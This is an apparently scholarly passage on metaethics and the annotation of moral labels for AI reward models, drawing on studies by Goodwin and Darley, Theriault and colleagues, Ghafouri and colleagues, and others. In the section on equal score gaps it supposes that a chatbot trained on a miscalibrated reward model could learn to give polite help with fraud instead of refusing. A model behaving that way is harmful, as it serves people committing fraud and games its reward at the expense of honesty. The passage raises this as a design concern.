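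She might prefer to treat the votes as evidence, as a latent-truth model does. To do so, she must trust the annotators' judgment, and on her view such trust is partly a moral attitude. For instance, she might approve of forming moral views as informed and impartial people do, and believe that these annotators are informed and impartial. This goes beyond what Streumer says, but it seems a natural extension of quasi-realism.

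A realist's position is not obviously better. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, imagine a machine that detects moral facts. Its users could check its answers only against their other values, principles and judgments about cases. A realist who wants to know whether annotators are reliable has to check their labels in much the same way.

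### What creeping minimalism leaves for an engineer

Quasi-realism may succeed so well that nobody can tell it apart from its rivals. In 2004 James Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism. As Simpson explains it, the minimal treatment of truth and belief extends to representation, properties and facts. If "stealing is bad" means that stealing is bad, then the sentence also represents stealing as bad and ascribes badness to it. In 2015 Blackburn accepted, as stated, the three claims that define Richard Boyd's version of moral realism.

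A realist and a quasi-realist could agree on every question in a label audit. They could agree that a particular label is correct, that the majority might be wrong, and that the annotators should have known better.

Dreier's solution, described earlier, is that realists and expressivists explain moral thought differently. A realist explaining what makes it true that Edith said that abortion is wrong, for example, will mention wrongness, whereas an expressivist will mention only states of mind such as Edith's and their effects on feeling and behaviour. Simpson thinks this is nearly right, but he would distinguish expressivists by their refusal to explain moral thought in terms of *representation*, since error theorists explain it that way without believing in moral facts.

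This difference does not seem to settle which statistical model to use, because Dreier and Simpson are discussing what a moral judgment consists in, not what causes people to make it. A latent-truth model has a hidden answer that influences what annotators report, which resembles a realist picture in which an act's wrongness leads people to call it wrong. But an expressivist can agree that deceit, distress and broken trust cause annotators to disapprove, and these features could produce agreement among annotators whichever theory is true. So it seems that a latent-truth model may fit moral labels well even if expressivism is correct, and that a good fit is no evidence for realism.

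Streumer goes further and argues that the remaining difference between expressivism and reductive realism is unimportant. He constructs a version of reductive realism that imitates quasi-realism. On this view, for an action to be wrong is for it to be disapproved of by whoever is *assessing* the judgment, who may not be the person who made it. If Fred disapproves of lying and judges it wrong, while Susan does not disapprove of it and judges that it is not wrong, each will count their own judgment as true and the other's as false. Expressivists who accept minimalism predict the same pattern.

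Streumer then imagines two communities whose members have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and call the same ones true. The only difference is that expressivism is true of one community and his reductive realism is true of the other. A member trying to find out which community was hers might ask people whether lying is wrong *because* they disapprove of it, but people in both would say no and mention something else, such as the damage to trust. She might also check whether people act on their moral judgments. That probably wouldn't help either, because a plausible expressivism has to allow for people who sometimes aren't moved by their own judgments. Streumer concludes that the difference is perhaps not philosophically important, and that philosophers should perhaps leave it to linguists.

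Streumer doesn't discuss training data, but his example extends to it. If both communities labelled the same 10,000 actions, they would produce identical files, and any statistical model would fit both equally well. A developer could not tell from the labels which theory was true, and would have no reason to wait for philosophers to decide between them before choosing a model.

Streumer claims only that *if* the quasi-realist's moves work, reductive realists can copy them. He acknowledges that an opponent could instead argue that if the moves can rescue even a view that starts out so plainly relativist, something may be wrong with them.

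His comparison also leaves out robust realism, the view that at least some moral properties can't be described in non-moral words. Robust realists will say that both communities lack a fact that makes either Fred or Susan mistaken from every point of view. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether such facts exist, but the labels wouldn't necessarily look any different.

### Whether an AI moral adviser needs a stance on realism

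Klincewicz and Frank appear to disagree with Streumer about how much metaethics matters in practice. They write that building an AI moral adviser "will inevitably introduce meta-ethical positions into the design". A realist's adviser would ideally work like a microscope, revealing moral facts that people cannot see unaided. An anti-realist's adviser would be more like an automated food critic, whose opinions are sophisticated but still matters of taste.

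Klincewicz and Frank see a danger in each. The microscope-like AI might recommend giving a liver transplant to one patient rather than another, against ordinary moral norms, and nobody would know whether it had discovered a moral fact or made a mistake. The AI that resembles a food critic cannot mislead people about moral facts in this way, but they have little reason to follow its advice rather than their own intuitions. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that anti-realism carries fewer serious risks but makes the whole project hard to justify.

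These two options leave out quasi-realism. In their 2016 paper, Frank and Klincewicz list Blackburn's and Gibbard's views as alternatives to a strict division between realism and anti-realism, but use that division for the rest of the discussion. A quasi-realist would reject the comparison with a food critic. She can say that an adviser's moral advice is mistaken, or that a user who ignores good advice acts wrongly, without treating morality as a matter of taste.

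The 2016 paper also describes a kind of system that needs no stance on realism. A machine could simulate how people make moral judgments, including their limitations, as a weather model simulates the weather. According to the paper, this approach is compatible with all metaethical positions because it copies human psychology whether or not that psychology detects moral facts. Most value models trained on labels are closer to this than to an instrument for detecting moral facts, since developers fit them to predict what annotators would say.

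The difficulty comes when a developer wants the model to improve on its annotators. A realist might hope that it will correct their false beliefs, and a quasi-realist that it will correct their prejudices, but both have to decide when the model may overrule the labels and how to tell an improvement from a malfunction. Klincewicz and Frank are right that an adviser's designer cannot avoid this decision, but she has to make it using moral views about which judgments are better, rather than a stance on realism.

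Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, attributes to Klincewicz and Frank the more specific proposal that the least demanding stance for people who want to accept an AI's advice as moral judgment combines anti-realism, cognitivism and the view that moral judgments need not motivate. The 2016 paper recommends this combination to engineers because it is the easiest to build. Klincewicz and Frank reason that symbolic programming languages and similar tools can process sentences, whereas nobody knows how to give a machine emotions or motivation.

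They concede that ease of construction doesn't make a theory true. The engineering argument is also dated, because a reward model is now usually a neural network that outputs a score. A score is no more like a sentence than it is like an emotion, so the form of the output supports neither cognitivism nor expressivism.

### Hybrid theories and two-part labels

In some of the hybrid theories mentioned earlier, belief and attitude are combined in a single state of mind, sometimes called a "besire", that both represents the world and motivates. Frank and Klincewicz report the usual objection that such a state would have to be both responsive and unresponsive to evidence.

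Michael Ridge's *Ecumenical Expressivism* (2006) avoids this objection by treating a moral judgment as two states. Roughly, the person approves in general of whatever a certain kind of ideal adviser would approve of, and believes something about what that adviser would say of the act. Someone who judges that the message-reading is wrong might approve of whatever an adviser who cares about trust would approve of, and believe that this adviser would condemn the message-reading.

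Ridge's theory suggests a label with two parts, though he was not writing about annotation. An annotator would first say which standards she accepts, for instance that partners are entitled to keep their messages private unless they have agreed otherwise. She would do this only once, since the attitude is general. For each story, she would then say whether the act breaks those standards. The developer could treat the first answer as an expression of attitude, preserving the share of annotators who give each answer, and treat the second as a fallible report that is right or wrong relative to those standards.

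Suppose 25 of the 40 annotators who did not call the message-reading wrong accept the standard about privacy but assumed this couple had agreed to share their phones. The other 15 reject the standard. On an ordinary form, all 40 tick the same box. With the two-part label, the developer could see that adding a sentence saying the couple had no such agreement might change the 25 answers but probably not the other 15.

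A developer should also be careful about pooling the second answers. On Ridge's theory, annotators who look to different ideal advisers have beliefs about different things, so one annotator's answer is not evidence about whether another's is correct. A latent-truth model would therefore make sense only within a group of annotators who share a standard.

The format has practical drawbacks. Many people can't state their moral standards, and some will choose whichever standard fits the verdict they have already reached. A list of concrete standards is also only a rough substitute for beliefs about an ideal adviser, which would be much harder to check. But a developer can try the format without accepting Ridge's theory. A cognitivist, for example, could use it and treat accepting a standard as one more belief.

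## Finding out what annotators take themselves to be reporting

An annotator who ticks "wrong" may be making a moral assertion, reporting disapproval or guessing what other people think. Before the main labelling begins, a developer can ask a small group of annotators which they meant. Psychologists who study folk metaethics, which is what people without philosophical training take moral claims to be, have already developed ways of asking, and their results give some idea of the answers to expect.

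### True, false or an opinion

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, social convention, taste and fact. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement, then classified it as true, false, or an opinion or attitude. In a second experiment, 76 people, nearly all of them Princeton undergraduates, instead said whether there could be a correct answer about whether each statement was true.

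| Statement (shortened) | Called it an opinion (first experiment) | Said there could be a correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad | 39% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is morally wrong | 42% | 83% |
| Consciously discriminating by race is morally wrong | 46% | 79% |
| Giving a large share of one's income to charity anonymously is morally good | 64% | 51% |
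| Helping a terminally ill friend who wants to die is permissible | 90% | 17% |
| Abortion before the third month is permissible | 92% | 22% |
| Driving through a red light because one is late for work is wrong | 20% | 86% |
| Humans evolved from earlier primates | 28% | 83% |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 97% | 17% |

The answers depended heavily on the issue. Only 13 of the 50 students classified all eight of their ethical statements the same way, as truth or as opinion, and only 9 of the 76 people in the second experiment did so. Strength of agreement alone did not explain the answers. The students agreed strongly that Bill Clinton was a better speaker than George W. Bush, for instance, but 88% of them called this an opinion.

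Calling a moral statement true doesn't show that someone believes in moral facts that hold whatever people think. In the first experiment, 80% said it was true that driving through a red light is wrong, even though the rule that red means stop is a convention. Only 54% said the same about racial discrimination.

Goodwin and Darley therefore also told each participant that someone else strongly disagreed with one of their answers, and asked what the participant concluded. The main options were that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, or that the participant might be wrong. They combined this answer with the earlier one into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective). Participants could score 3 only if they treated the statement as having a correct answer and held that one side was mistaken.

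| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Goodwin and Darley conclude that people treat ethical statements almost as objectively as facts. That conclusion is too broad, because they asked about disagreement only where a participant had a strong view, and they chose nearly the same ethical statements for everyone. In the second experiment, 97% of participants answered the disagreement question about the lifeguard exam, and 89% answered it about the bank robbery. Nobody in either experiment answered it about abortion, which 92% of participants in the first had called a matter of opinion.

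A third experiment, with 247 Princeton students, did cover abortion, along with a gift to charity and a false alibi. How objective a student considered one of these issues only weakly predicted how objective they considered the others. Students who based their ethics on a divine being tended to consider all three more objective, but political outlook made no detectable difference.

### Three separate scales

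Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) thought that people might see a moral claim as both fact-like and preference-like. In *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*, they recruited 68 adults online and showed them 72 claims (24 moral, 24 factual and 24 about preferences) without saying which were which. Participants rated how far each claim was about facts, about morals and about preferences. They used a separate scale for each, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), so a high score on one did not force a low score on another.

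| Kind of claim | About facts | About morals | About preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5.46 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Moral | 2.11 | 4.82 | 4.21 |
| Preference | 1.57 | 1.21 | 5.68 |

Participants rated moral claims as far more about preferences than facts. They rated the claims as slightly more about morals than preferences, but this difference was barely significant once the analysis accounted for the choice of claims. The claims included that buying sandals made in sweatshops is wrong and that school libraries should ban Harry Potter. The researchers deliberately left out controversial issues such as abortion.

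The participants were mostly socially liberal, averaging 5.3 on a scale where 7 was the most liberal. This might matter less than it seems, because in a supplementary study with claims adapted from a standard moral questionnaire, people of all political views rated moral claims as more about preferences than about facts. This held for claims about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

It is harder to tell what participants understood by "about preferences". Some may have meant that the truth of a moral claim depends on what people prefer. Others may have meant only that people disagree about the claim, or that the speaker cares about it. Someone could give a high rating in either of the last two senses and still think the moral question has a correct answer.

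### What the brain scans add

In their second study, Theriault and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people, again mostly liberal, while they read the same 72 claims and rated their agreement. Moral claims and preferences both produced more activity than facts in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people think about other people. The researchers found no region that was more active for both moral claims and facts than for preferences.

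However, facts and preferences both produced more activity than moral claims in the left middle frontal gyrus and in the upper parietal lobe on both sides. In three other regions, which people use to think about what others believe and want, moral claims produced more activity than either facts or preferences. So the scans do not show that the brain treats moral claims simply as preferences.

To find out why moral claims and preferences overlapped, the researchers ran an item analysis, which looks for features of individual claims that predict brain activity. They asked 18 other people how much each claim made them think about someone's experiences, thoughts, beliefs or desires. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings, neither moral claims nor preferences produced significantly different activity from facts in the medial prefrontal cortex. They concluded that the overlap arose almost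 entirely because both kinds of claim tend to make people think about minds.

These results support a weaker conclusion. In the upper of the two prefrontal regions, the estimated difference between moral claims and facts fell from 0.222 to 0.119, so about half remained. The mental-state ratings were also not a significant predictor once the analysis included the type of claim. And thinking about minds is compatible with any view of moral truth. Someone who reads that looking through a partner's messages is wrong may well think about how the partner would feel, even if she is certain that the claim states a fact.

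### Why some moral claims seem more objective

In a follow-up, *Theory of mind network activity is associated with metaethical judgment*, Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2020) compared the moral claims with one another. They had written six that most people would accept, six that most would reject, and twelve on which they expected no strong consensus. A new group of 49 people rated the widely accepted claims as more about facts than claims of the other two kinds.

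The researchers then returned to the scans of the original 25 people. Moral claims that were more fact-like produced less activity in the brain regions used for thinking about minds, and those that were more preference-like produced more. They suggest that these regions respond to surprise. When someone says that parents should make sacrifices for their baby, listeners learn little about the speaker because nearly everyone thinks so, whereas they learn much more from hearing an unusual moral view.

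This follow-up also weakens the earlier item analysis. Ratings of how much a claim made people think about mental states did not predict activity among moral claims, whether the question was about minds in general, other people's minds or one's own. The ratings predicted activity only among preferences. How much a claim makes people think about mental states therefore does not seem to explain why some moral claims are more preference-like than others.

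According to Beebe, Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people treat a moral statement as more objective when they think others agree with it. They also found that people treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise of good acts. Studies that only compare existing claims leave the direction of influence between consensus and objectivity unclear. People may call a claim factual because everyone accepts it, or they may assume that everyone accepts it because it seems obvious to them.

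Annotators are therefore probably least inclined to see a right answer on the items where the developer's interpretation of the labels matters most. If all 100 annotators condemn a bank robbery, the majority verdict and the share of votes lead to much the same label. The message-reading case divides people, so many of the 100 may regard it as at least partly a matter of opinion, but the developer would have to ask them to find out.

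### Why the studies disagree

Theriault and Young, in *Not as distinct as you think*, give two reasons for the difference between the 2008 and 2017 results. One is that people who have to choose between "true", "false" and "opinion" cannot say that a claim is partly fact and partly opinion, so moral claims may look more separate from preferences than people think they are.

Their other reason is statistical. Goodwin and Darley averaged over a few ethical statements, so their tests support conclusions about those statements but not about moral claims in general. The 2017 analysis treated its 24 moral claims as a sample from a larger population, which allows a broader conclusion if the sample is fair. A set that leaves out controversial issues is not a fair sample of everything a chatbot might have to discuss.

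The results also conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Averaged over all the ethical statements in the first experiment, Goodwin and Darley's students chose "opinion" 62% of the time. The students' objectivity scores were high mainly because the question about disagreement concerned cheating and robbery. That question also measures something different from the 2017 scales. A person can think a claim is about what people care about and still think anyone who rejects it is mistaken.

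The disagreement question may itself make people more likely to treat moral claims as objective. Theriault and colleagues suggest that people may describe their moral views as more fact-like when they have to defend them, and being told that someone disagrees could have that effect.

Participants' answers also depend on who the opponent is. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo report that judgments of objectivity vary with the moral claim and the method, and particularly with whether the two people who disagree are similar. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) used disagreements with an alien party about harmful actions, and found high rates of objectivism after changing the design, including the alien party's capacity to understand the action. Participants who imagine that an opponent has misunderstood the act, or lives in very different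 circumstances, may say that neither side is mistaken without holding any general view about moral truth.

The mix of annotators may also affect the result. In both studies in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), younger participants treated ethical statements as less objective than older participants did, and women treated them as slightly less objective than men did. Results from Princeton undergraduates or liberal online volunteers may therefore not hold for another group of annotators.

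According to Moss et al. (2025), earlier findings suggest that people's thinking about morality is pluralistic, because the same person seems to treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative. This fits most of the evidence above better than a general claim that people see morality as fact or as preference. It is also a reason to ask annotators about particular items, rather than once about morality in general.

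### What annotators' answers cannot show

None of these studies tests expressivism, because people's opinions about what moral claims are about do not show what state of mind the claims express. A fluent speaker can misdescribe the grammar of her own language, and she may likewise be mistaken about what she is doing when she calls an act wrong.

Goodwin and Darley treat "the other person is surely mistaken" as a sign of objectivism, but a quasi-realist who disapproves of cheating will choose that answer too. A high rating for "about preferences", taken literally, fits subjectivism, which Ayer rejected, rather than expressivism.

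In a later review, Goodwin and Darley (2009) ask how far people see an ethical belief as representing an objective fact rather than a merely subjective preference. This contrast leaves out attitudes that make demands on everyone, which are the kind most expressivists have in mind. Participants who think of ethical beliefs in this way have to choose the closer of two answers, neither of which fits their view.

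A developer needs to know only what annotators meant by their labels, and does not need them to settle what moral judgments are. People can misreport what they meant too, but it is the simpler question.

### A short pre-test

The following pre-test adapts questions from these studies. It is a suggestion and not a validated instrument, and the numbers are rough guides.

1. Recruit about 50 people from the group that will do the labelling. Ask them to label 30 real items on the real form, including several likely to divide them. Mix in a few plain questions of fact and taste.
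2. Return to six of each person's own labels. For each, ask how far she was reporting that the act is wrong, that she disapproves of it, and that most people in her community disapprove of it, with the wording adjusted to fit her verdict. Use three separate scales, so that she can give a mixed answer.
3. Show her an opposite label from someone in the same group who read the same text. Ask whether that person is mistaken, whether she might be mistaken herself, or whether neither need be. Then ask her to explain the disagreement in her own words.
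4. Give half the group step 3 before step 2, to see whether hearing about an opponent changes what people say they were reporting.

The explanations in step 3 matter because some disagreements come from picturing different situations, not from different moral views. One of Goodwin and Darley's students had pictured criminals firing into a crowded street, but thought the other person might have pictured police officers trying to catch a criminal. The researchers excluded such answers, but a developer should keep them because they show which items need more detail.

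| Result of the pre-test | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Annotators mostly report what their community thinks | Checking labels against a survey and correcting those that miss; rewording the question if the developer wanted annotators' own verdicts |
| They mostly report their own disapproval and say that neither side need be mistaken | Keeping each person's answer, or the share who gave it, and not overwriting the minority |
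| They mostly report that the act is wrong and say that one side is mistaken | Treating labels as moral assertions and trying a latent-truth model, if there is separate reason to think the annotators reliable |
| They had imagined different facts | Adding the missing detail and collecting those labels again |
| Their answers differ from item to item | Handling groups of items differently, and recording which group each item belongs to |
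| Their answers depend on the order of the steps, or they treat plain facts as matters of taste | No conclusion until the developer has revised the questions and run them again |

On the evidence so far, answers will most likely differ from item to item. A developer should look at the results for each item before averaging, since an average near the middle could come from annotators who are all unsure or from two groups who are quite certain of opposite answers.

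Even if nearly all the annotators say they were reporting whether reading the messages is wrong, she may keep the 60/40 split if she wants to know how common each view is.

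## Separating moral attitudes from likings in pairwise comparisons

An annotator who picks one of two chatbot replies may be condemning the other, or she may just like the one she picked better. A liking is a favourable attitude that makes no demand on anyone else, such as a taste for short sentences. Her click is the same in both cases. Expressivists need to explain how moral attitudes differ from likings, because not every attitude is a moral one. Their answers suggest questions a developer could ask annotators.

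### What marks off a moral attitude

Expressivists can't define moral disapproval as disapproval of something because it is wrong, since they use disapproval to explain what it is to think something wrong. Ayer spoke of a special moral feeling, but Kauppinen (2009) points out in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* that no such feeling accompanies every sincere moral judgment. Later expressivists have mostly looked at the role the attitude plays in a person's life.

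Blackburn describes an ascent from pure preferences to preferences that a person would like others to share. Higher up are preferences that she demands of others, so that she opposes people who lack them, and Blackburn thinks ethics begins at about this point. Suppose an annotator prefers a polite reply to a curt one, and a refusal to help with fraud to a reply that helps. She probably doesn't mind if a colleague likes curt replies, but she may well think worse of him if he sees nothing wrong with helping the fraudster.

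Blackburn also describes values as the concerns that people want to keep. The annotator can expect to lose her taste for polite replies without being troubled, but she would probably be dismayed to think that she might stop caring about fraud. She would also say now that helping with fraud would be wrong even if she came not to mind it, whereas she would have no reason to go on asking for polite replies if she came to enjoy curt ones. *On Standing One's Ground* (Sinclair 2014) quotes Blackburn's view that our responses explain why we *say* cruelty is wrong, but do not make it wrong.

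Gibbard distinguishes moral attitudes from likings by their link to guilt and resentment, described earlier. Björnsson and McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, note one advantage of this criterion. Someone who wants you not to do something, but insists he wouldn't hold it against you, doesn't seem to think it wrong.

Philosophers have found counterexamples to all of these marks:

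| Proposed mark | Difficult case |
|---|---|
| Wanting to keep the attitude | Someone who dislikes Wagner's music may approve of her dislike and resist losing it |
| Demanding that others share the attitude | People who condemn murder want others to condemn it too, and not merely to find it ugly, so the demand already has to be for a *moral* attitude |
| Thinking guilt appropriate | Someone who fires a foreign housekeeper because his presence upsets the children may think she should feel guilty, yet still think it was the right thing to do |
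| Linking wrongness to guilt and resentment | A society that responds to wrongdoing with shame and contempt instead still seems to make moral judgments |

Asking people to imagine that their own attitudes had changed has a similar problem, because a music lover may insist that Bach would still be great if she lost her taste for him.

Blackburn thinks a strict definition of the moral attitude isn't worth seeking. Harold (2008), in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?*, agrees that the boundary is unclear, but still wants to explain why moral and aesthetic attitudes usually seem different. He suggests looking at what people should do when they disapprove of their own attitude. A man who condemns all torture should stop doing so if he concludes that condemning it without exception is morally mistaken. But a reader who prefers the poet John Ogilby to Milton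 may go on preferring him even if she decides that expert critics have better taste than she does.

Björnsson and McPherson instead propose a cluster of five features. Typically, a person who judges an act wrong is averse to it, accepts the judgment rather than merely having a feeling, and is ready to argue with people who reject it. Her grounds are that the act intentionally harms or endangers others or breaks rules that sustain cooperation. She is also disposed to some hostility towards the wrongdoer, and often towards people who see nothing wrong, though this can be as mild as withholding a small kindness. A judgment can lack some of these features and still count as moral.

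A rough account of this kind is enough to sort most annotators' choices. Circularity is also less of a problem for a developer than for an expressivist. The developer can ask annotators whether they chose for moral reasons, because she isn't trying to explain what "moral" means.

### Moral conviction and strong liking

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction directly, by asking people how far their position on an issue, such as abortion, reflects their core moral beliefs and convictions. They measure attitude strength separately, for instance by asking how important the issue is to the person.

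In studies published in 2005, people with greater moral conviction about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, even after the researchers controlled for attitude strength. Groups whose members disagreed about such an issue also had more trouble finding a procedure to settle it. The wish for distance resembles the opposition in Blackburn's ascent and suggests that moral conviction is more than strong liking. But these studies concerned public issues on which many people already had a position, whereas an annotator may never have thought about the request in front of her.

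The difficulty of agreeing on a procedure also matters for anyone who combines labels. Sinclair discusses two cases from David Enoch. In the first, two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis. They can fairly settle this by tossing a coin. In the second, two people must choose between a joint plan that causes dogs serious pain and one that doesn't. The person who objects to the pain may refuse to toss a coin and insist on the other plan.

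Enoch argues that expressivists can't explain the difference between moral conflicts and conflicts of preference, since on their view both are between preferences. Sinclair replies that the attitudes differ psychologically. He compares moral attitudes to an environmentalist's concern for wilderness, which she endorses on reflection, would resist losing, considers very important and hopes to persuade others to share. He thinks people are sometimes entitled to stand their ground on such a concern even if no independent moral fact supports them. If he is right, a developer who accepts expressivism still has reason to treat moral choices differently from stylistic ones.

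### Equal score gaps

A preference model treats moral attitudes and likings alike if annotators' votes split the same way. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two options' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses one over the other. If 70% of annotators prefer a polite reply to a curt one, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same if 70% prefer a reply that refuses to help with fraud over one that helps.

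Suppose a clear layout beats a messy one by 70 to 30 as well, and the reward model simply adds these effects:

| Reply | Politeness | Layout | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the fraud, politely and clearly | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Refuses, curtly and messily | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the model, the two gains in style outweigh the moral loss. The fraudulent help leads by 0.85, so the model predicts that 70% of annotators would choose it. But if the 70% who chose the refusal would do so however well the other reply was written, then 70% would choose the refusal here too, the opposite of what the model predicts.

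An annotator who slightly prefers politeness and one who is appalled by fraud each contribute one choice, so the model mistakenly treats the two attitudes alike. A chatbot trained on the model's score could then learn to make harmful replies more pleasant instead of refusing.

The problem is smaller when annotators nearly all agree, because the gap is then much larger. If 99% of them prefer the refusal, the gap is about 4.6, and it would take six stylistic gains of 0.85 to outweigh it. The danger is therefore greatest where annotators are divided or careless. The problem is also limited because a neural reward model need not simply add these effects. If its training data include polite fraudulent help paired with curt refusals, it can learn that politeness matters little in such cases.

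It is less clear whether people themselves use a single scale. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, scanned the brains of 25 students while they made two kinds of choice. In one, they chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs later. In the other, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save up to ten people. The patient's criminal record varied from none to that of a serial killer.

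Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction tracked the value that students placed on lives, while activity in the lower medial prefrontal cortex tracked the value they placed on money. Ugazio and colleagues conclude that the brain values lives and money in at least partly distinct "neural currencies". They acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether other people were involved, and that people may still compare the two kinds of value after processing them separately. So the study doesn't show that a single score must misrepresent people's values, or how to weigh politeness against fraud.

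### Whether annotators have a preference at all

Some choices express neither a moral attitude nor a liking. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of annotation response. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. In each, one annotator scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of response | What it is | Example | Suggested treatment |
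|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
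| Measurement artifact | The answer results from a fault in the task or a misreading of it | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether an annotator gives similar answers when the same item comes up later, when its wording changes, when the order of presentation changes, and when different items raise the same value. They ran the repetition test on PRISM and the wording test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. Both datasets contain ratings, so the results may not carry over exactly to pairwise comparisons.

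In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same annotator gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as an unsettled genuine preference. They report that all the inconsistent scores on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. But this follows largely from their definitions, which separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gives people any basis for a preference.

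In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. Annotators' ratings of the two prompts in these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across all seven pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases. That figure overstates annotators' inconsistency, because in the other four pairs one prompt was more harmful and deserved a higher rating.

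When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They report in their abstract that filtering also moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. In their main analysis, however, 13.19 points is how much higher the more consistent half of the annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts, on average, than the less consistent half. If both halves rated the same number of prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

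Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise, which would average out. The filtered verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter may therefore select for strictness as well as for settled opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

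A stable answer may also be a mere liking. Ghafouri and colleagues count an attitude as a genuine preference whether it reflects the annotator's values or her tastes. An annotator who dislikes exclamation marks and always penalizes them would pass all four tests. Blackburn's idea of persistence is more demanding because it concerns what a person *wants* to go on caring about, not just whether her answers stay the same.

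Conversely, an unstable answer may be a moral one. An annotator who keeps changing her mind about whether a chatbot should help a user deceive a dying parent may be weighing honesty against kindness each time. If a developer removes her answers as unreliable, the remaining labels will come from people who find the question easy. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend caution with constructed preferences because such preferences carry some information about which considerations matter to the annotator.

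### Preferences and the values behind them

Even a stable choice doesn't show why the annotator made it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It could represent a disposition to choose one of them, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. A developer who knew which of these it represented still wouldn't know why the person ranked that option higher.

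Annotators' reasons matter when a model has to judge something new. Suppose two annotators give the same label, both choosing a refusal to help with fraud, but one does so because she cares about honesty and the other because the refusal is shorter. If the next pair contains a long honest reply and a short dishonest one, they will probably choose differently, and the developer could not have predicted this from their first labels.

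Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs the results against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing doesn't settle which option is better. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

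A defender of preference learning can accept that preferences come from values. A choice can be good evidence of a person's values even if the values are more basic, and a reward model trained on enough varied choices may learn to respond to honesty without anyone labelling it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an approach in which a reward function treats values such as helpfulness as features and computes a score from them, and they say there is much in its favour. They also grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person would make would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations.

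They object that this approach still assumes people can always weigh their values against each other. It also treats an idea such as helpfulness as a simple feature, although judging whether a reply is helpful means working out what the user is trying to do.

The defence works best where the training data separate the possible reasons for a choice. If people often choose between long honest replies and short dishonest ones, a model can learn whether honesty or brevity usually matters more to them. The defence works less well for the fraud example above, in which each comparison varied only one thing. More comparisons of the same kind would make each 70% estimate more precise, but would not show how people weigh politeness against fraud.

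An expressivist could accept most of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say. A person could construct her choice partly from her acceptance of a norm against fraud, or from her disapproval of people who tolerate it.

### Keeping the difference in the data

One remedy is to ask annotators a few questions after some of their choices. The following wording adapts the marks above to the fraud example and is a suggestion, not an established test:

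1. How far does your choice reflect your core moral convictions? (0 = not at all, 4 = very much)
2. Would you think worse of someone who saw nothing wrong with the reply you rejected?
3. Suppose you came to like the rejected reply. Would it still be wrong for a chatbot to give it?

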